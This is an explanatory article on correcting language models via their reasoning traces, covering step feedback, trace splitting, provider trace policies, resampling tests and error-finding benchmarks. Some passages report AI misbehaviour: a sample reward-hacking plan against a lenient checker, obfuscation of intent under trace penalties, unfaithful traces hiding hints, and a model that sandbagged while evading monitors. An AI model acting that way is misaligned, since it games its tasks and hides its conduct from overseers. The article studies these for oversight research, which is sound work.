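# Correcting AI models through their own reasoning text

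## What it means to correct a model through its reasoning

Many large language models write out their working before they answer, in text called a reasoning trace or chain of thought. Because the trace is ordinary writing, a person or a training program can object to a single sentence in it, instead of only accepting or rejecting the final answer. Correcting a model in this way can mean changing what it writes in one conversation or changing the model itself.

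Take a small problem. Pens cost £2 for three. Ana buys 12 and pays with £20. How much change does she get? Suppose a model writes:

1. 12 / 3 = 4 groups
2. 4 × 3 = £12
3. 20 − 12 = £8 change

The right answer is £12. Step 1 is fine. Step 2 multiplies the four groups by the number of pens in a group when it should use the price of a group, so it ought to read 4 × 2 = £8. Step 3 subtracts properly and inherits the mistake. (The figures 8 and 12 appear in both the right and the wrong solution with their roles swapped, which makes the slip easy to miss.)

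A teacher would circle step 2. This is step feedback, which means a correction, score or label for one particular step. A program that compares the last line with "£12" and returns "wrong" gives outcome feedback, which depends only on the result.

### The trace, the answer and the summary

Commercial systems separate the trace from the answer. According to OpenAI's guide for developers, its reasoning models may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) on a single problem. Customers pay for those tokens but do not receive their text. Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent documentation for the Claude models, describes blocks of "thinking" that arrive before the response, in which the model restates the question, tries approaches and drops the ones that fail. The text customers can read in those blocks is a summary written by a different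 model, and no setting returns the raw trace.

A summary of a model's reasoning is hard to correct because it can leave out the mistake. For Ana's pens, it might read "worked out the cost of twelve pens and subtracted it from £20", which describes the trace fairly but shows no specific error to mark.

The trace can affect the answer because the model generates each new token based on the text before it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, defines the state as the prompt plus every token written so far, and the action as adding the next token. If step 2 contains "£12", the model writes step 3 with that figure in its input. Replacing it with "£8" changes the input and can therefore change step 3. How much a given model relies on what it has written needs to be tested.

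### Dividing a trace into steps

A trace of 20,000 tokens is harder to divide into steps than Ana's three-step trace. *TRACES* (2026), a paper on cutting long traces short to save cost, found no agreed definition of a step in the literature. It lists four methods in use: splitting at every sentence, splitting at every paragraph break, having the model print a special marker between steps, and asking a model to divide the text afterwards. Paragraph breaks are the most common choice. *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) supports this choice by citing PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on steps that used line breaks as boundaries, but notes that few direct tests of the practice exist.

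*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) tested the rule of splitting a trace into steps at its blank lines. It sampled 200 blank lines from each of two collections of traces and had three language models vote on whether the reasoning moved on to something new at each one. They found that it did at 33.5% of the blank lines in one collection and 28.0% in the other, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% within steps. The paper takes this as support for the rule, and the low rates within steps do suggest that a step seldom holds two separate thoughts. But roughly two blank lines in three fall in the middle of a thought. That is tolerable for locating an error, because a fragment of a thought still points to a place in the trace, but it makes it harder for a judge to decide whether the fragment is correct on its own.

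Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Jury* that the rule can split a piece of code, a multi-line derivation or a list of cases, and that it breaks down when a model uses single line breaks. They therefore cut only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence, and they number the steps so that a judge can cite step 14 and a person can look it up. They decided against having a large model do the cutting, partly because it may alter the text.

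Two papers try to keep a model from changing a trace's text while splitting it into pieces. In *Diverse Alternative Reasoning Traces for Hard Math Problems* (2026), a fixed rule splits the trace at punctuation and line breaks, and the model decides only which of those splits are real boundaries, so it never rewrites anything. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) lets a model copy out the pieces, but instructs it that they must join up into exactly the original text. This matters because a correction to a sentence that wasn't in the original trace is of little use for resuming the trace or for training.

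These rules all concern form. *StepWiser* (2025) proposes a standard for content instead, in which each step has a single purpose and an unbroken line of logic, and a new step begins wherever the work enters a new phase. By that standard, Ana's first two lines could arguably count as one step, "find the cost". The label "wrong" would then apply to a step whose first half is right.

### Four things to do with a wrong step

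A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it responds to any text. Two of the ways to correct a model using a wrong step in its reasoning don't change its weights.

A user can point out the wrong step in a message: "Step 2 multiplies by the number of pens, not by the price." The model reads this with the rest of the conversation and tries again. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for a better method in *Deep Interaction* because models often admit a mistake and then repeat it.

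The user can also edit the trace, for example by changing step 2 to "4 × 2 = £8" and deleting step 3, and let the model continue from there. The natural continuation is 20 − 8 = £12. Zhou and colleagues' system instead combines the edited trace with the original question in a new prompt, and the model answers afresh. In one variant, they also train a small second model to tidy up the edited text, but they don't change the model that answers the question. Whether the user sends a message or edits the trace, the correction is only in the text of that conversation, so the same model may well multiply by three again when asked about pens in a new one.

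Scoring steps during training changes the model's weights. A person or a program marks step 1 right and step 2 wrong, and training then makes the model more likely to write steps like step 1 and less likely to write steps like step 2. Step 3 is valid arithmetic on a false figure, so scorers need a convention for marking it. People cannot mark millions of traces by hand, so developers often train a separate model, called a process reward model, to predict the marks.

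Training on a corrected version also changes the model's weights. In *InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the model compares its own failed trace with a reference solution, finds the first wrong step and writes a single replacement for it. The researchers then fine-tune the model (train it further) on the steps before the error, followed by the replacement. For Ana, the training text would be "12 / 3 = 4 groups. 4 × 2 = £8".

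Feedback can address the intentions expressed in a trace as well as false steps. Suppose a model working on Ana's problem writes, "The checker accepts any number from 5 to 15, so I will put 10." The statement about the checker may be true, but the plan is reward hacking, which means earning the reward through a flaw in how it is measured, without doing the task. That sentence would be useful to a monitor, a person or model that reads traces to detect misbehaviour. Feedback on intentions can use the same methods as feedback on arithmetic, but it may not have the same effects.

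### Why outcome rewards treat every step alike

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several complete attempts at a task, called rollouts. A grader, which may be a program or another model, gives each one a reward, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make whatever earned a high reward more likely. With outcome rewards, the grader scores only the final answer, giving 1 for "£12" and 0 for anything else.

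In the simple form that Yang and colleagues describe, the training process compares each rollout with the others on the same problem. The rollout's "advantage" is its own reward minus the group's average:

A = r − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Suppose the model tries Ana's problem four times and three attempts reach £12, so the average reward is 0.75. Each successful rollout has an advantage of +0.25, and the failed one has −0.75. The update multiplies the log-probability of each whole rollout by its advantage. The log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in a rollout receives the same multiplier. In the failed rollout, "12 / 3 = 4 groups" and "4 × 3 = £12" both get −0.75, because the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

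Credit assignment is the problem of working out which steps led to a right or wrong answer. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), asks which step caused the failure if a solution of 200 tokens ends in a wrong answer. One common response it lists is to rely on many samples, since comparing them can identify a bad step without anyone labelling it. If all four of Ana's rollouts open with the same correct first step, that step gets three pushes of +0.25 and one of −0.75, which cancel. The bad multiplication occurs only in the failed rollout, so it keeps its full −0.75.

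However, this works only when traces are short and each group of rollouts mixes successes and failures. Zhang calls the uniform signal a crude approximation that works for shorter attempts, and notes that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. At that length, two rollouts share little beyond the question. Yang and colleagues found that more than 60% of first errors in failed traces came after the fiftieth step, so a penalty on the whole rollout also penalizes many correct steps. On a set of olympiad-level problems, over 80% of their groups contained no successes at the start of training. Every reward in such a group is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

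Outcome rewards can also reinforce bad reasoning. A trace could make Ana's mistake in step 2, get £12, and then report that figure as the change. Because the answer is right, the reward is 1, and training reinforces the misread price.

Some methods soften this. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review by Zhang, distinguishes GRPO and REINFORCE, two widely used algorithms that send the same signal to every token, from PPO, which uses a learned prediction of future reward to estimate a separate advantage for each token. PPO's estimates still start from the grader's reward, and Zhang reports continuing debate about their quality for language models. Process supervision adds new information by training on feedback about individual steps, so step 2 can lose reward while step 1 keeps it.

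### Where the idea came from

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an early demonstration of editing a model's reasoning. Yao and colleagues prompted language models to alternate between actions and "thoughts", which are pieces of text that change nothing in the outside world but join the context for whatever the model does next. One test was ALFWorld, a text game about doing chores in a simulated house. One run failed because the 17th entry in its log contained a hallucinated statement. A person deleted that sentence and added some hints to the thought at entry 23, and the run then succeeded with no change to the model's weights. Yao and colleagues pointed out that the person edited only two thoughts, whereas playing the game by hand would have meant typing tens of actions, and that changing a few actions might not have changed the rest of the model's behaviour. This is a single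 example with no success rate, and they left systematic study to others.

The case for supervising reasoning as a general policy owes much to Ought, the organisation that developed the research assistant Elicit. Ought described a spectrum from process-based systems, which people build from understandable sub-tasks and supervise step by step, to outcome-based systems, which training optimises as a whole for final results. *The spectrum* (2022) gave two reasons to prefer process-based systems. First, for many important tasks, such as forecasting over decades or setting policy, outcomes arrive too late to learn from. Engineers had no record of similar launches for the James Webb Space Telescope, so they trusted it because they understood its plan and its modules. Second, a system trained on outcomes will eventually have an incentive to game the measurement, and a sufficiently capable one might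 do so by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions.

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, put Ought's approach into practice. A developer splits a task into several calls to a language model, inspects the intermediate outputs, finds the call that fails and repairs it. On held-out tests, accuracy in describing the placebo used in a medical trial rose from 25% to 65%, and accuracy on questions about research papers rose from 38% to 69%. These gains give only limited support to Ought's argument, because the developers had the correct answers to check against throughout, and the argument is most persuasive for tasks where nobody has them. On the easier task of deciding whether a trial used a placebo at all, the multi-call program scored 98% and a simple keyword search scored 94%. Most of the work was repairing a program, with little training of the model,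 so Ought used "process supervision" to mean more than training on step feedback.

Reppert and colleagues at Ought predicted that without better infrastructure, outcome-based training would "eventually crush" their alternative on performance. That forecast has held up rather well for reasoning models. According to Zhang's history of the field, reinforcement learning on final answers produced the long, capable traces of DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1.

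Whether step feedback works better than outcome feedback in practice, after accounting for the labour of judging steps and the judges' errors, remains an open question. The answers from Ana's four rollouts were enough to identify the bad step, even though her trace makes it look as if step feedback must work better.

The other question is whether step feedback makes traces less revealing. In an article on showing Claude's thinking to users, Anthropic speculated that models might learn during training that their thoughts are on display. Suppose training penalises the sentence about the checker that accepts any number from 5 to 15. The model might stop exploiting the checker, or it might keep answering 10 and stop writing the sentence. The second outcome is obfuscation, because the trace would no longer show what shaped the behaviour.

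## Checking that the reasoning can be seen, edited and relied on

A user can spot a wrong step in a model's reasoning and still fail to correct the model. The sentence the user sees may come from a summary, the reasoning may no longer be available to the model when the user objects, the provider may reject edits, or the step may never have affected the answer. Providers' documentation covers the first three problems, but testing whether the step affected the answer requires an experiment.

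### What the user sees

Many commercial models show the user no reasoning unless a developer requests it. According to Anthropic, the newer Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return empty thinking blocks by default, and the developer must change a setting to get a summary. Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and older models return a summary by default. OpenAI also sends summaries only on request, and developers may have to verify their organisation first. Its responses include a count of reasoning tokens, so a developer can tell whether a hidden trace exists and how long it is.

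Some of the text in a Claude thinking block may be progress updates rather than summarised reasoning. Several recent models write these short notes between tool uses to let the user know what they have found and what they will do next. If the developer has asked for summaries, the notes look the same as summarised reasoning, so a user who objects to "Confirmed that the fault is in the login file" may be disputing a status report.

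Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer is not a reliable workaround. Anthropic warns that several of its models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, might refuse.

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run the models and read every token they write.

### What the model still has

When a model answers a follow-up message, it can use its earlier traces only if they are included in its input. By default, Claude Opus models from 4.5 onwards, Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards and all Fable and Mythos models keep the thinking from every earlier turn, provided the developer's program sends it back. Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, keep only the thinking from the current turn, because Anthropic's system removes the rest when the user sends a new message.

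By default, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models include any available reasoning from previous turns, while earlier models drop it. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists persisted reasoning as a supported feature for the GPT-6 family, but it may not be on by default. Developers can check the reasoning.context field in each response to see which setting the model used.

Switching models can also remove the trace. If a user moves a conversation from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, the new model can't read the old model's thinking, and the system leaves it out without returning an error. OpenAI removes reasoning when a conversation moves to another model family or to a less capable model in the same family.

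Suppose we give Ana's pen problem to a model that keeps only the current turn's thinking, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Its trace contains the bad multiplication, 4 × 3 = £12, and it answers that Ana gets £8 change. The on-screen summary reads, "Found four groups of pens, costing £12 altogether, and took that from £20." The user replies, "The £12 is wrong. Go back and fix that step."

By the time the model reads this message, the trace has gone. The summary was never in its input either, because a different model wrote it for the user. The model has the question, its own answer of £8, and a complaint about a £12 that appears nowhere else in the conversation. (The only 12 in the question is the number of pens.)

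The model may well solve the problem again and get it right, since the problem is easy. But it cannot look up what it did, so any explanation it gives of the mistake is a guess. On a harder problem, it might repeat the mistake or change something that was correct. The user can avoid this by putting the whole correction in the message: "Twelve pens make four groups at £2 each, so they cost £8." This works whether or not the model still has its trace.

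Losing the reasoning trace can visibly harm a model's work even when nobody is trying to correct the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug in its coding product in spring 2026. Engineers meant to clear old thinking once from any session idle for over an hour, but the program cleared it again on every later turn. Claude kept editing files and calling tools with less and less record of why it had chosen to, and users complained of forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The company took more than a week to find the cause.

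### What a developer can edit

Neither company lets customers edit the trace. Each Claude thinking block carries a signature, an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, and Anthropic's system rebuilds the trace from that copy when the developer sends the block back. If the block arrived empty, the system ignores any text the developer adds to it. Claude models from 4.6 onwards also reject prefilling, in which the developer writes the start of the model's reply and the model continues it. A developer therefore can't directly put "4 × 2 = £8" into Claude's trace and have the model continue from there.

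The text before a trace is now hard to change as well. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, each thinking block depends on the exact instructions, tools and messages before it. If a developer clarifies the pen question to "£2 for each pack of three" after the first answer and sends back the old thinking, the request can fail with an error. The developer can have the system drop the affected blocks instead, but then the model answers without them.

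Anthropic's support article, also called *Preserved thinking*, explains that the restriction is meant to stop competitors from training their own models on Claude's reasoning, a practice known as distillation. Encryption alone did not prevent this, because users could get Claude to print the reasoning inside a block by altering the conversation before it. The restriction covers every account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but only accounts created since 31 August 2026 on Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5.

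OpenAI introduced a similar check with GPT-6.2, but its system removes the reasoning instead of returning an error. Inserting or editing text before a piece of reasoning triggers the removal, but deleting a whole item or adding a new one at the end does not by itself. The response records what the system removed and why, but a developer who doesn't read that record could easily assume that the model still has the reasoning. With both companies, the safe place for a correction is a new message at the end of the conversation, although GPT-6 also accepts corrections while it is still working.

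Whoever runs an open-weight model controls its input, so they can delete or rewrite a sentence in the trace, or cut the trace short and have the model continue from there. They are also responsible for keeping the trace between turns. Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, warns developers that if they rebuild an earlier reply by hand and leave out its reasoning field, the model loses access to that reasoning.

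### Testing whether a step affected the answer

To test a reasoning step, researchers delete, alter or resample it, then let the model continue. The model's output varies between runs, so they need many continuations to compare how often each answer appears with and without the change.

*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) describes early tests of whether models rely on their written reasoning. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning traces short, corrupted them and paraphrased them, and found that models could still reach correct answers. This suggested that some written reasoning justifies an answer the model would have given anyway.

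When a step is deleted, the model may write it again. For example, if "4 × 3 = £12" is deleted from the pen trace, the model may produce the same line next, so an unchanged answer doesn't show that the step had no effect. Altering a step has a different weakness, because the new text may be something the model would never have written.

Resampling uses only the model's own text. For step 2 of the pen problem, with invented figures, it would go like this:

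1. Cut the trace just before step 2 and let the model finish it 100 times. Suppose 25 of the continuations end in £8.
2. Cut the trace just after step 2 and let the model finish it another 100 times. Suppose 95 now end in £8.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second. Writing step 2 raised the chance of the wrong answer by 70 percentage points.

The same test on step 3, "20 − 12 = £8 change", might show a rise from 95% to 99%. Step 3 states the wrong answer, but a rise this small would mean that the step does little to cause it.

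Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, call this difference the advantage of a step:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the text so far and a is the step. V(s) is the expected reward when the model continues from s, and Q(s, a) is the expected reward once it has also written a. The reward can be 1 for a correct answer, or 1 for whatever answer the original trace reached, as in the pen example. Unlike a rollout's advantage, this advantage is computed for a single step.

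A resampled step may just reword the original, which would hide the original's effect. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore discarded replacements that were too close in meaning to the original. They took ten hard mathematics problems that a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and studied one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 continuations with it and 100 without it, then measured how much the two sets of answers differed.

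Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, had more effect than sentences that retrieved facts or did calculations. Calculations scored highest in a cruder test, in which Bogdan and colleagues interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer at once. They explain the disagreement by noting that an earlier plan may already determine which calculations the model will do. If so, a user who corrects a calculation may be correcting only a consequence of a mistake in the plan. The evidence comes from only twenty traces from one model, but it seems sensible to check the plan for mistakes before fixing the arithmetic.

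Du and colleagues used far more traces, collecting 1,800 from each of three small Qwen3 models with extended thinking mode off. They ran 50 continuations from each step. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the chance of reaching the trace's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In the smallest model, only about 2% of steps met that standard, and the share was lower with thinking mode on.

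The wording of a reasoning step is a poor guide to its effect. In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similarly worded doubts about its work. The first was that it might have set the problem up wrongly, and this changed nothing. The second was that it might have misplaced point A. This led it to find a sign error, and its chance of reaching its final answer, which was correct, rose from about 52% to 94%.

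Du and colleagues tested how well language models could pick out the consequential steps from the wording of the trace. They compared the models' scores with a noise ceiling, an estimate of the best possible score given the randomness in the resampling. The best model not trained for the task scored about a ninth of the ceiling on familiar problem sets. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of the ceiling on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% on traces that ended in a correct one.

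The gap is partly good news for anyone correcting mistakes, because they will mostly be reading traces with wrong answers. But Du and colleagues suspect that some of the gap is spurious, since the error in these traces is often in the line that states the final answer, which is easy to find. Their judges were fairly small models, and stronger ones might do better.

Without thinking mode, the models were set on their wrong answer from the first step in only 1% to 3% of wrong responses. With thinking mode on, the figure for the smallest model was 12.4%. So in these tests the trace usually contributed to the error and contained something to correct. But with thinking mode on, the smallest model drifted gradually towards its wrong answer in 59% of cases, and a single step accounted for at least half of the move in only 24%. A long trace may therefore have no single wrong step for a user to find.

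A step with no measured advantage can still be necessary. If the model would almost always start by writing "12 / 3 = 4 groups", its chance of success is about the same before and after that line, even though later steps use the 4. Du and colleagues make the same point about evaluating logical expressions. Resampling measures the effect of the step the model chose, but a person planning a correction wants to know the effect of the corrected step. On an open-weight model, they can test this directly by swapping in the corrected step and comparing many continuations from each version.

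### Influences missing from the trace

The trace sometimes omits what drove the answer. Chen and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) by adding misleading hints to questions and checking whether the reasoning mentioned them. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often left out what had driven their answers. For some kinds of hint, the traces were faithful as little as 25% of the time.

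Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight reasoning models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints included a professor's opinion, a supposed earlier answer by the model and a leaked answer key. The models gave the wrong answer that the hint pointed to in 10,506 responses. Words related to the hint appeared in both the trace and the answer in 32.4% of these cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. A user who reads only the answers would therefore miss the hint in about two-thirds of these cases.

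The 11.8% is a rough figure. Young searched for keywords such as "professor", "source" and "pattern", a method that can miss paraphrases and pick up unrelated uses of the words. A trace may also mention the professor's opinion but still present the conclusion as independent work. Some of the wrong answers may have been ordinary mistakes that happened to match the hint. Young also reports, from a companion study, that measured faithfulness can vary by up to 30 percentage points depending on how traces are classified. Comparing the 11.8% with Chen and colleagues' 25% therefore does not show that traces have become more faithful.

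Du and colleagues combined a hint with resampling. They gave the smallest Qwen3 model, in thinking mode, 100 moral dilemmas in which most people had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, with and without a hint suggesting otherwise. The model gave the hinted verdict 37% of the time without the hint and 95% of the time with it. The share of traces containing at least one consequential step was 58% without the hint and 15% with it. In most of the traces with the hint, no step mattered much, including any that mentioned the hint. A trace can therefore mention an influence on the answer and still contain nothing worth editing, because the prompt has largely determined the answer before the reasoning begins.

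A newer model's reasoning trace can reveal less than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its trace, and better able to control what the trace contains. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform without being caught. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden inside ordinary-looking text, and found that Astra misbehaves less often than Sol. Even so, a trace with nothing incriminating in it is weaker evidence about what produced an answer when it comes from Astra than when it comes from Sol.

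### Correcting a step that did not drive the answer

If a model chose an answer because of the professor's opinion, correcting a line of algebra in its trace doesn't remove that opinion's influence. The model can accept the correction and reach the same answer another way. In training, marking that line wrong would push the model to write something else there, but it could still tend to follow professors' opinions.

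A change of answer doesn't prove that the step mattered, either. A model told that step 2 is wrong may switch its answer simply because someone disagreed with it. The objection is a cue, and the moral dilemmas show how strong a cue can be. On an open-weight model, the user can separate the two effects by replacing the step without comment and letting the model continue many times. If the answers shift, the content of the step was responsible.

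Users of Claude or GPT models can't do this, because they can't cut or edit the raw trace. But if they suspect that a hint or an irrelevant detail determined the answer, they can remove it from the question, ask the new version several times in separate conversations, and compare the answers with those from several fresh runs of the original. This can reveal an influence that doesn't appear in any trace, and the user can then correct the prompt instead of the reasoning.

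## Finding the step that went wrong

If a model's steps shaped its answer, correcting the answer means finding the step to change. People and models usually look for the first error, which in the pen problem is step 2, "4 × 3 = £12".

Later steps build on earlier ones, so correcting the first error lets the model redo everything that followed from it. The first error is also easier to agree on than a full list of errors. Benchmarks differ on how to label steps like step 3, which contain no new mistake but rely on an earlier one. In some, annotators stop at the first wrong step, while in others they count every step that relies on an earlier mistake as wrong. Step 2 is the first error under either rule.

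### When the first error is the wrong target

Most errors in a long trace don't affect the final answer. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini models to map which steps relied on which in 1,260 traces from five models, and to judge the steps. In the reasoning models, 79.6% of the wrong steps had no connection to the final answer, often because the model had abandoned that line of work. Another 6.0% fed into a right answer, and 14.4% led to a wrong one. The 79.6% may be too high, because the automatic maps contain mistakes and a missing link would make an error look unused. Even so, the first false statement in a long trace is quite likely to be harmless.

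Models also correct themselves as they go. Lee and colleagues counted about 19 checks of a recent step per trace and about six of a completed answer. When a model explicitly replaced a step, the new version was correct 84% of the time, compared with 64% for the original. If Ana's trace had continued, "Wait, a group costs £2, so that's £8," a user who then objected to the £12 would be telling the model something it had already worked out.

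Some false statements in a model's reasoning are deliberate. For example, a proof by contradiction starts from an assumption that the model intends to refute, so marking it wrong would penalise a sound method. The step to look for is therefore the first error that the final answer depends on.

A faulty step may look fine when the model makes it. An unjustified assumption, for example, may not cause a contradiction until ten lines later, and a checker that reads forwards will flag the contradiction instead of the assumption. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore check whether the preceding text supports each step and whether that step supports the next one. If a step is supported but doesn't support the next, the error is somewhere nearby. Their system splits that stretch of the trace into smaller pieces, checks again, and then compares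 earlier steps as possible sources of the error. They report better results than forward checking on medical, structured and open-ended problems.

### Asking a model to find the error

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) studied finding a mistake separately from fixing it. They built BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 traces by Google's PaLM 2 on five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction, arithmetic, and Dyck languages, which involve closing brackets in the right order. Each of the first four has 300 traces, 255 with wrong answers and 45 with right ones. At least three people without special expertise read each of these traces and marked the first error, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program labelled most of the Dyck traces.

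Five models then had to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best but was right only 52.9% of the time overall, even though untrained people could spot the errors. Asking about each step separately found more errors but also raised more false alarms on traces without mistakes, probably because each extra question is another chance to flag a step.

In the second half of the experiment, Tyen and colleagues used the true location of each error. They cut the trace just before the wrong step, sampled replacements until one differed from the original, up to a limit of eight, and let PaLM 2 finish from there. They didn't tell the model what was wrong or change its weights. On tracking shuffled objects, this fixed 43.9% of the wrong answers, compared with 20.4% when they cut the trace at a random step. On the other tasks, it fixed between 18.0% and 36.9%, compared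 with 5.2% to 21.6% for random cuts.

Tyen and colleagues concluded that models were held back by failing to find errors, and that fixing a known error was easier. The random cuts show that some of the gain came from trying again. The method also made up to 11.4% of the correct answers wrong, depending on the task. That matters little when most answers are wrong to begin with, as in this dataset, but the researchers calculated that a model with 99% accuracy on the shuffled objects would fall to 92.8%.

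In a simulation, this kind of repair was still worthwhile if the error location was right about 60% to 70% of the time. A small model trained to find errors was tested on each of five tasks after training on the other four. It beat prompting the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five, but its accuracy never exceeded 38%.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the error-finding test with reasoning models. They compare OpenAI's o3, at 64.3% to 92.0% depending on the task, with GPT-4 at 17.1% to 62.3%. Those GPT-4 figures match the ones Tyen and colleagues got by showing it the whole trace in a single prompt. GPT-4 did better on most tasks when they asked about one step at a time, so the table includes its best result from any of their three methods (for Dyck languages, on a smaller sample).

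| Task | GPT-4, single prompt | GPT-4, best method | gpt-oss-120b | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 44.3% | 50.7% | 64.3% |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 78.3% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 44.0% | 90.7% | 91.0% |
| Dyck languages | 17.1% | 44.3% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

The improvement is large by either measure on arithmetic and Dyck languages, but it almost disappears on shuffled objects. o3 also reaches the 60% to 70% range on every task, so the title of Tyen and colleagues' paper no longer describes the best models on these puzzles.

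Seeing a correct solution helps a model find the first error in a wrong one, but less than one might expect. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested six models on wrong solutions to school problems and to harder competition problems. On the competition problems, GPT-4o found the first error 39.3% of the time without the reference solution and 43.7% with it. One difficulty is that a wrong solution may use a different method, or take six steps where the reference takes three, so the steps don't match.

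They got better results by first having the model rewrite the wrong solution into a correct one while keeping its method. With that version to compare against, GPT-4o reached 49.4%, and Llama 3.1 405B rose from 24.1% with no help to 47.9%. But Qwen2.5-72B-Math, which was trained for mathematics, fell from 45.0% to 19.1% on the school problems. It often left the real error in place and invented later steps to reach the answer it had been given. This is a risk for methods such as *InT*, in which a model uses a reference solution to locate its own error. None of the six was a reasoning model like o3, so the scores are out of date. But they also found that the ability to solve a problem was only weakly related to the ability to find the error in a solution, and that may well still be true.

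Srivatsa and colleagues also found that models placed misunderstandings much later than they occurred, but showed no such pattern when they mislocated calculation errors. Ana's step 2 is a misreading of the question that looks like a calculation, and a model might well notice that kind of error too late.

### Harder benchmarks

ProcessBench, long the standard test of finding the first error in a mathematical solution, mixes school and olympiad problems, most of which have a single short answer. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a harder successor, *Hard2Verify*, from 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent olympiad problems. Most of these problems are open-ended, so a checker can't rely on comparing the last line with a known answer. Mathematicians took more than 500 hours to label the 1,860 steps, including three rounds of review, or about two and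 a half hours per solution.

The score combines two rates:

F = 2ab / (a + b)

Here a is the share of sound solutions that the checker passes, and b is the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies the step that went wrong. A checker that passes everything has b = 0 and scores 0. Many weaker models came close to this, marking nearly every step correct. On a scale of 0 to 100, GPT-5 scored 69.7, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b 60.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.5. The process reward model that did best on ProcessBench scored 78.3 there and 37.3 here.

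In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang and colleagues tested newer models on Hard2Verify, but asked them to judge every step, which is easier than naming the first error. GPT-5.4 scored 85.3, no better than the 85.8 GPT-5 had scored with the same prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 with a different prompt. It was usually right when it flagged a step as wrong, but it missed more than a third of the wrong steps.

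Checking a solution several times helps catch errors that a single check misses. Wang and colleagues had three copies of gpt-oss-120b judge each solution independently and then debate their findings. The group scored 82.3, while the best single copy scored about 69. This cost about 6 cents per solution, compared with 40 cents for one pass by Opus 4.6. Most of the benefit came from pooling the separate judgements, but a simple majority vote did much worse because the copies seldom flagged exactly the same step.

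The solutions in Hard2Verify are tidy exam-style proofs with about nine steps each. DeltaBench uses long reasoning traces from science, coding and general reasoning, which are closer to what a user would need to correct. Opus 4.6 scored 58.4 on it and the group of three scored 61.5. Stronger models have come out since, but those scores suggest that finding errors in raw traces is considerably harder than finding them in finished proofs.

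### Outside mathematics

Experts in other fields may disagree about where the error is, or whether there is one. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) collected flawed solutions in medicine, science, law, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with strict grammar, and had experts describe or locate the errors. Two clinicians assessed a model's long answer to each of 319 difficult medical exam questions, taking a median of 29 minutes per question. For 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer, so Recchia and colleagues left those questions out of the main results.

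A single clinician, tested in the same way as the models, identified the recorded error in 34.4% of the flawed medical answers, and almost every model did better. In Lojban, an expert identified 86.7% of the errors, and every model scored well below that. The models date from early 2025 or before. A Claude model decided whether two descriptions referred to the same error, so a low score may mean that an expert found a different flaw or described the same one in other words.

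People, too, are more likely to miss bad reasoning when its conclusion is right. Recchia and colleagues gave programmers explanations of why a piece of code was correct or faulty. The programmers identified the recorded flaw 59.6% of the time when the explanation's verdict was wrong, and 26.4% of the time when the verdict was right but the reasoning was bad.

### Locating an error by sampling

When the right answer is known, resampling can also locate an error without anyone judging the steps. A prefix is the part of a trace up to some point, and its value (V(s) in Du and colleagues' formula) is the chance that a continuation from there reaches the right answer.

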